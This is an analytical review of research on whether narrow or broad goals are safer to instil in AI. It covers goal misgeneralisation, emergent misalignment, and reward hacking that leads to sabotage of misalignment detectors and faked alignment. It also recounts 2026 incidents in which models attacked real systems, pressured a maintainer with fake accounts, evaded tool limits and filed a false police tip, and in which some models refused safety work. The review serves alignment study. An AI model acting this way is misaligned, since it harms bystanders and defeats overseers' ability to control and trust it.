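Wentworth's "Just Retarget the Search" proposal is a way to choose the pointer without relying on examples. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he assumes that researchers have excellent tools for reading a network's internal workings. They would use these tools to find the AI's concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and the process that searches for ways to achieve goals. They would then rewire that process to work towards the concept.

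If this worked, training would no longer decide which goal the AI had, so the AI could not end up with an unwanted goal just because that goal was simpler. Pointing the AI at human values would be about as hard as pointing it at strawberries. In the earlier notation, A(b) and A(n) would be nearly equal and both quite small.

Wentworth assumes that the network's concepts match human ones well enough, which is the natural abstraction hypothesis. He also assumes that training produces a general search process that can work towards different targets. Such a process would have something close to the goal slot that Soares does not expect to find.

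The alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted the assumption about search. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work is then deciding which plans to consider. If the model learned to do that for its old goal, giving the search a new goal may not be enough to redirect the model.

Wentworth answered that many shortcuts work for any goal. In a maze, for example, a person can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide to the exit or any other destination. He also pointed to a colleague whose jobs had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settling neighbours' complaints and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People evidently have some process that can pursue new goals, though Wentworth thinks they act mostly out of habit. Shah came to accept that a trained system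 could plausibly work as Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the tasks they had learned. *Highlights*, a record of the debate, includes the complaint that researchers lack agreed names for the mechanisms being debated.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose search could in principle aim at having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. It would be much worse at this than at winning, because its methods for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are designed for winning. Similarly, an AI retargeted from an easily measured goal to human values might lose much of its competence, and the two AIs in the comparison would then no longer be equally capable. The maze network that Mini and colleagues edited had a related weakness, since it was harder to send to places far from its usual route.

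Wentworth, too, expected some targets to be easier than others. Researchers would probably have to compose the target in the AI's internal language instead of finding a ready-made concept for it, and he guessed that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values". He also thought the method was not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and he wanted a target that would fail gracefully. That preference is more about the harm a near miss would do than the length of the description.

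### Which views the mathematics supports

Barnett and Kosoy have good mathematical grounds for denying that a broad goal must be much harder to specify than a narrow one. A short pointer can pick out something very complicated if the AI already has a clear concept of it. Yudkowsky's claim that complexity makes a preference harder to install is right when developers have to teach the goal piece by piece, but much weaker when they can use a concept the AI already has.

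Soares's view has more limited support. Narrowing the goal is useless if developers cannot influence an AI's goals at all, but the formulas cannot show that they have no influence. The value of b depends on training methods, so researchers have to find it by experiment. They also need experiments to learn which of several equally successful goals a network will adopt.

Arguments about length do little to support task AI, because a safe task may take more words to describe than "do what people would endorse". The case for task AI depends on whether an AI with a limited job can safely have more errors in its goal, and Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how much harm an error would do.

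## Whether training can instil one narrow goal and nothing else

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers can find out which goal a network has learned by training it and then changing its surroundings. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. Reaching the coin is a narrow goal that is simple to describe and easy to check. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

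The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right, not to look for a wall. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the coin mattered to a trained agent. After training on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, the agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where it had been moved. A program that made random rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the entire difference of 3.6 points.

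When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000), the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. The cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, and that Mini and colleagues later examined, kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

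In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. It had learned to pursue a means as a goal, much as the AI in Turner's diamond story comes to value power.

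As with the maze network, a simple goal did not guarantee success, but these experiments don't show that a broad goal would have been as easy to instil, since nobody trained the same agents on one. More things probably tend to accompany a broad goal, and developers would have to separate the goal from each of them. But some rival goals are hard to separate even from a narrow one. To teach an AI the difference between copying a strawberry and convincing its operators that it has copied one, the operators need training cases in which they penalise the AI even though it has fooled them.

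### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

The CoinRun agent learned something different from its intended goal, but language models can also learn much more than the intended behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the spread of one narrow kind of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on programming requests and answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

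It did so in about 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions. But the researchers had picked those questions because they produced interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't either if the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Because the code in the second control was unchanged, the broad misalignment seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom examples gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when a question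 had a similar classroom framing, though GPT-4o models hardly did so at all.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and mathematics. A GPT-4o model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not have this effect. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers also produced broad misalignment, even though this gives a model much less information than examples do, since each answer receives only a number.

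Other models are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between effect size and model size was 0.67. If that trend continues, narrow training could have wider side effects in more capable systems, and reassuring results from small models may not apply to them.

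Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learned most of the narrow skill before they became broadly misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 training steps, when its answers to other questions were still normal. Stopping early enough to avoid measurable misalignment would have kept at least 90 per cent of the skill in five of the seven runs that showed broad misalignment, and 75 and 87 per cent in the other two. Developers can therefore sometimes instil a narrow habit with few side effects if they stop training at the right moment.

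But a model can pass ordinary tests and still have the wider problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Shard theory would predict a habit tied to one context, but this habit was wider than the training, which involved only recipes.

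### Why the behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that the model learned about from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into separate features, and looked for features that became more active after the bad training. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

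Such features appear to come from fiction and other writing about villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villainous characters and domination. On this account, the model already has a broad concept of a bad character, so the fine-tuning only has to select it. This fits the earlier point that a short pointer can pick out something complicated.

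A rival explanation is that misalignment spreads to questions the model represents similarly to its training questions, without the model adopting a character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far the original model's internal state for each test question was from its average state for the training questions. After training, the model gave worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness" across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing their content cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such relationship.

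Distance predicts well where a model will misbehave, but it does less to explain why training on insecure code should produce praise for Nazis and not just more bad code. The two accounts may each be partly right. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark published in November 2026, still treats the cause as contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rates shift substantially when different judges score the same answers. Both accounts imply that when developers train a model on a narrow goal, what spreads depends on what the model already associates with the training examples and may have little to do with where the developers think the task ends.

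### Forcing the narrow solution

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Ed Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues tested whether a model can learn one bad habit and nothing else. A model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions, but also to about 40 per cent of general ones.

Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When the researchers added enough good advice to eliminate the general misbehaviour, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

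They succeeded by penalising change outside medicine. For each medical example, they had GPT-4o write a parallel one in another subject, such as finance. Training then tried to lower

L(medical) + λ · D(other subjects),

where L measures how badly the model predicts the bad medical advice, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new model on the other subjects. This divergence is zero when two models give every possible answer the same probability, and grows as they come apart. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

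With a weaker penalty, some models seemed to have learned only the narrow habit, but when the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made, the models became generally misaligned. They had already learned the broad habit, but too weakly for it to show in their answers.

The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions in three set-ups, from a single steering vector to a larger set of trainable weights. They call a solution efficient if a small change to the model achieves a low loss. They measured this by scaling the learned change to different sizes and recording the loss on the medical examples at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change. Even at its best size, the narrow solution had a higher loss on the examples it was supposed to fit.

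To measure stability, they mixed in random noise y at right angles to x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y.

With ε = 0.6, for example, the new change is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.6 times the noise. At every noise level, the narrow solution lost more accuracy than the general one. When the researchers started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical advice, the model became broadly misaligned again.

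Oddly, a generally bad model is better at giving bad medical advice than one that is bad only on medical questions. One explanation suggested in the discussion of the results is that a narrow model needs a reliable internal test for whether a question is medical, and incurs a high loss whenever the test fails. The loss on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. A narrow model gives it 0.9 in the 95 per cent of cases it recognises as medical and 0.001 in the rest. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is 0.45, twice that of the general model. A sceptic replied that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Another commenter noted that GPT-4o had written the bad advice in response to a short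 instruction to be subtly misaligned. Following that instruction everywhere may be easier than learning when to apply it.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong run that kept the model better behaved in general while fitting the narrow data at least as well. This agrees with Turner and Soligo's result, although early stopping shows that training can pass through fairly narrow solutions before reaching broad ones.

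These results suggest that requiring "and nothing else" can add to A(n), the difficulty of aiming at a narrow goal. To limit training to the narrow goal, the researchers had to show the model other subjects and penalise changes in how it responded to them. The original chat model was a good reference for this penalty because it already behaved well, so the narrow solution relied on earlier training towards a broad target. The penalty would be much less useful to developers who had no well-behaved model to start from.

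### Whether useful goals behave the same way

All of these experiments taught models to do something bad, which limits what we can infer from them about a harmless goal like copying strawberries. A doctor who gives harmful advice but is otherwise decent is a strange character whom few texts describe, while a decent technician who copies strawberries is an ordinary one. A useful narrow job may therefore fit the character a model already has more easily than a narrow harmful behaviour does.

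The restraint in the strawberry task is less ordinary. An AI that could cure diseases but has to leave the rest of the world alone might be as unusual a character as the otherwise decent doctor. Training it to ignore everything outside one room might teach it to be indifferent more generally. This is speculation, since the studies of narrow misalignment did not train models on restraint, but restraint is the part of the task their results most likely apply to.

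Narrow training in good behaviour might also produce broader good behaviour. Evans raises this possibility of "emergent alignment" in the interview that Qureshi summarises. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then found that further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment they had measured, even when the examples were about an unrelated subject. If good behaviour spreads this easily, a broad good goal could be easier to instil than a narrow one that has to stay narrow.

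Some of this recovery may be superficial, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models recovered after a handful of good examples, but the quick recovery largely disappeared once researchers evened out the lengths of the answers. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its answers to ordinary questions became almost entirely normal, but when they asked for answers in the format of the original code, 0.41 per cent were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that cue. In both studies the model had behaved well before the bad training, so the good examples may have restored an old disposition rather than created a new one.

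Schreiber and Goldstein found that even training on secure code slightly worsened some models' answers to unrelated questions. They therefore counted only the difference between models trained on secure and insecure code as emergent misalignment. But a developer who wants to add one harmless skill and change nothing else would have to count the whole change from the original model.

### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

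In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the bad behaviour and trained it on purpose. Anthropic's study of November 2025, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, is closer to what might happen by accident. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the job, for instance by ending a program before the tests could run.

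The model then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. It reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. CyberScoop also reports that it disrupted monitors, framed colleagues and cooperated with hackers. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming work.

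A computer can easily check whether a program passes a set of tests, but in this study the model learned to cheat the check, and the cheating led to its other behaviour. A goal that is easy to check therefore loses much of its advantage if the AI can pass the check by cheating.

The researchers changed how far the misbehaviour spread by describing the cheating differently. In some runs, they told the model at the start of each task that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic uses it in training Claude. Strict warnings against cheating increased the other misbehaviour, because a model that cheats despite them also learns to disobey.

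The permission may work because it leaves less for training to change. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that a suitable instruction narrows the gap between what the model would already do and what the training examples show. A model told to cheat doesn't need a new disposition to do it. The finding resembles the classroom control in the original experiment, where the code was the same and only the reason for writing it changed.

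Attempts to reproduce the study have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat in most set-ups, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. It appeared mostly in two tests, including one where a model could frame a colleague for misconduct. One model framed the colleague 65 per cent of the time, while its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8 per cent. The effect of inoculation was also unclear, and the highest rates on the two tests came from models given inoculation prompts.

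Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on other evaluations. When told that their only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable here, models cheated just as much but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. In this case, telling the model that its goal was narrow helped limit the effect of training on its other behaviour.

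Inoculation can also leave a model with misaligned behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that made false answers acceptable. Without the instruction, the model seemed normal. When the researchers put the instruction back and asked about other subjects, the model gave misaligned answers between 11.6 and 21.6 per cent of the time. The lower rate came from training the model on its own earlier answers. So the wording of a task can confine the side effects of training without removing them. None of these studies compared a narrow goal with a broad one, but they suggest that two developers who train equally capable models on the same narrow task could get very different results if they explain the task differently.

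### Specific principles and a general one

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made a more direct comparison in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They asked whether a model needs separate rules against particular faults or can work from the principle "do what's best for humanity". Constitutional AI replaces human ratings with ratings from an AI that consults written principles. The researchers collect pairs of answers from a model and have another model pick the better answer in each pair according to a principle. They then train a preference model to score the chosen answers higher, and its scores can serve as the reward for training a chatbot.

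The specific principles covered five faults in what a model says: desire for power, desire for survival, desire to replicate itself, a taste for risk, and insistence that the model has its own identity. The researchers wrote four principles for each. The general version was nine wordings of one idea, such as which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. In the cleanest comparison, two 175-billion-parameter preference models learned from the same questions and pairs of answers, and only the principles behind the ratings differed, so capability was nearly fixed.

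The researchers tested both on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. The model with specific principles did a little better overall on these faults, though the model with the general principle came close on several. The model with the general principle did worst on the desire for an identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time. That fault has the least obvious connection with the good of humanity. The same model did better than the one with specific principles on two wider tests of whether answers were harmless, honest and helpful.

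The general principle worked well only in the largest model, with a big improvement between 52 and 175 billion parameters. Smaller models may not have learned enough about what is good for humanity to apply it. The improvement with size supports Barnett's view that a broad goal becomes easier to convey as models learn more, and it suggests that results from weak systems exaggerate the advantage of narrow rules.

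Kundu and colleagues also trained chatbots from the same partly trained model. They trained one on the general principle and human ratings of helpfulness, and a second on the same kind of ratings and Anthropic's usual, longer list of principles against harmful answers. When a user asked what it would do to protect something essential to its survival, the second chatbot suggested hiding it and building up its own power. The first answered that its role was to serve humanity and that its own survival should not come first. People who compared the two in conversation found them about equally helpful and nearly equally harmless. A third chatbot, trained on the general principle without the helpfulness ratings, became evasive after about 250 training steps.

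This is good evidence that a broad principle need not be much harder to train than a list of narrow ones, at least for what a model says. It is weaker evidence about the strawberry task, because the specific principles described faults to avoid and none gave the model a limited job to finish. The researchers also never trained a chatbot on the five-fault preference model alone, so the cleanest comparison covers only models that judge answers, not ones that act. They caution that stated desires may not reflect any real ones. They also warn that the short principle leaves the hard questions of value to an AI whose reasoning people cannot inspect.

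### Anthropic's case for explaining values

Anthropic now favours broad values for Claude, with a few narrow rules. Its *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) contrasts giving a model clear rules and procedures with cultivating good values. The main reason for preferring values is that Claude will meet situations its makers did not foresee. Anthropic argues that a model can apply broad principles in new cases only if it understands why people want it to behave in a certain way, and that rules can go wrong when a model follows them too rigidly.

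Anthropic grants that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to inspect and test, so it keeps what it calls hard constraints for some especially dangerous actions. For example, Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Such constraints are narrow because they are short and concern one subject, but they only rule things out. An AI can obey all of them while pursuing almost any goal, so they supplement a goal without replacing it.

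The argument from unforeseen situations is strongest for a general assistant, whose users may ask about anything. An AI with a single job in a closed room would face fewer surprises, so a rule would be less likely to misfire. But the strawberry AI would still have to invent a new biotechnology, and its makers couldn't write rules for methods they hadn't imagined. The experiments on emergent misalignment are another reason to favour explanations. If a model draws wider conclusions from what it learns to do, a rule that sometimes makes it act badly could also lead it to act badly in other situations.

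Experiments from 2026 only partly support the idea that explaining a behaviour to a model controls what it learns from later training. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and essays, explaining that cheating on tests helps developers find and fix weaknesses. After training on them, Llama 3.3 endorsed this view, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. But when the researchers then trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models.

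Documents did work when Jose and Stastny used them to teach a new association between cheating and particular ethical opinions. Models that later learned to cheat took on those opinions. The researchers conclude that such training can add a connection between ideas more easily than it can break one. They also describe a 2026 study by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, which found that the effects of training on alignment documents often did not survive later training or carry over to more realistic tests. Anthropic's explanations may work better than the documents about cheating, because most of them agree with the text about good conduct that a model has already been trained on. By the same reasoning, explaining why an AI should copy a strawberry and then stand idle would be less effective.

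## Whether capable models keep to the goal they were given

An AI can learn the intended goal and still depart from it later. A goal that holds in ordinary use may fail when the AI becomes more capable, works for longer or has more options, and these changes usually come together. Length alone can make a large difference. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a harmful shortcut at each step of a job, and each step is independent of the others. Over n steps, the chance that it takes at least one is

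1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 18 per cent over 200 steps and more than 99 per cent over 5,000. A narrow goal reduces this risk if it makes the job shorter. The strawberry goal wouldn't do so by much, because the AI would first have to invent the biotechnology.

In 2026, developers and government testers caught several capable models taking harmful actions during small, well-defined jobs. Most of these goals would have been hard to make simpler.

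### A test with one thing to find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack. In one test, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated computer network. This goal takes few words to describe and stays within one subject. The job ends when the model has the flag, and a computer can check the result by comparing two strings.

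Mythos 5 went outside the simulated network. In the most serious run, in July 2026, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* counts 19 such actions across all the models, in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

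The conditions were unusual. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure everything they could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks wrongly, so that the tasks had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

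Advocates of task AI value a bounded goal partly because the AI can finish it and stop. A model that cannot find the flag never reaches that point, so a small job becomes an open-ended search for some way to succeed.

### What Mythos 5 knew and what it did

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July run to find out why the model attacked. When a long job fills the space a model has for text, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 hints or direct statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. In some trials they let the model continue while another program simulated the responses, so that nothing reached the outside world. In others they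 asked the model directly about the target.

After about four statements were added to the summary, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

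If Mythos 5's only problem had been a lack of information, it should have stopped once it could say that the attack would hurt someone. Instead, it behaved badly despite giving good answers. Yudkowsky and Barnett argued about this gap between predicting what people want and wanting it. The large effect of the order not to attack complicates the comparison, because Mythos 5 evidently gave some weight to what its instructions allowed, though it seems to have given very little to the harm itself.

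Another reading is that the model had good judgement but didn't apply it. A direct question prompts a model to consider harm, but nothing in a hacking exercise does. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If this reading is right, developers could do a lot of good by getting models to consider harm without being asked.

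But Mythos 5 also argued itself out of the right answer. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. One was that the system clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Another was that the project contained a file of notes for an AI coding assistant, as many real projects do. Every bad argument they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect the motive was to finish the task.

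Anthropic found the same thing in a separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems. Fresh copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Having a task to finish apparently changed how the model interpreted the evidence.

Other models had the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models had a clear gap. The findings also rely on what models write about themselves, which does not always include the reasons for their actions.

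### More capable models and newer ones

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the July incident was a fluke. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reasons it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
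| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with capability from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent, and between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher. We would expect these increases if some of the weaker models' good behaviour came only from being unable to misbehave. A tester who looked only at GPT-5.5 could easily have missed this pattern.

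The later Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, so more recent models need not be worse. But they also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result of 32 per cent is hard to interpret too, because the model correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated.

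Anthropic got worse results than AISI for the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which AISI recorded at 1 per cent or less. In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, which could be solved only by going outside the stated limits, both were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They did better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but a developer could learn little from either figure about how often they would misbehave in real use.

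Every model in the table had an equally narrow goal, so the goal's breadth cannot explain why one model attacked in most runs and another in none. This fits Turner's argument that the danger of a task depends on what else the AI cares about. But the models also differed in capability, so the comparison isn't a clean test of his argument.

### Bad instructions, weak restraint or too much zeal

When a model causes harm while doing a small task, its users may have stated the goal badly, or the model may have failed to keep to the goal or pursued it too hard. The 2026 incidents include examples of all three.

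Anthropic's assessment from September 2026 covers four incidents in hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

During one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Opus 4.7 had realised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the names matched and the company could be reached from the exercise network. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A better statement of the task would probably have prevented most of this harm.

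Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It uploaded a malicious package to a public library that programmers install software from, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In replays, it stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. It was still more responsive than the model in AISI's replays, which continued after 16 explicit corrections. The two sets of replays started from different situations and used different wording, and nobody has yet explained why the models responded differently.

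An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it understood that its target was real. But when Anthropic replayed that run, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck the first time. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, which it had no way to finish without the flag.

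Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers confirm that a task has a solution, say what is in and out of bounds, and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of facts ("You do not have internet access"). AISI's replays support the advice about phrasing, since a single order worked where 16 statements of fact had not. These precautions would make narrow tasks safer, but they do so by making the task descriptions longer.

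In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases of Claude models acting in unintended ways on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool, and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

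Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted through a police web form. The model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it reported having seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and several other things, but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

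A longer list of prohibitions would have covered this case, but people don't usually need a list to know not to invent evidence about a murder. Whoever wrote the instructions had also already tried to think of everything, much as the user of the Outcome Pump did. In most of the other cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it. A better description of the goal would have added little in those cases, because the model could already see from a fee or an access limit where it should stop.

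Most of the evidence fits models pursuing their task too far. Anthropic's September assessment calls the fault "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". Anthropic found no sign in those four incidents that Claude had any goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. Models can also act on motives of their own. In other research, Anthropic describes models acting against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and confirmed no instances. Two of the Claude models did frequently refuse to do the work.

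So the models mostly had the goal people gave them. This is weak evidence against the view that developers cannot give an AI a goal they choose, at least for present systems and tasks like these. It is stronger evidence against the hope that a simple goal is a safe one. Finding a flag is about as simple as a goal can be, and the harm came from what the goal left out, such as the interests of a stranger who maintains a piece of software. An even simpler goal would not have protected the stranger. A goal that included the interests of bystanders probably would have, but that is a broader goal. Yudkowsky's older remedy for task AI, low impact combined with mild optimisation, might also have worked, because a model willing to report failure would have had no reason to leave the network.

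### Failures that follow no goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, doubt that the typical failure of a capable AI will be so purposeful. They ask how much of a model's error comes from making the same mistake every time and how much from making different mistakes. They use a standard identity from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no common direction.

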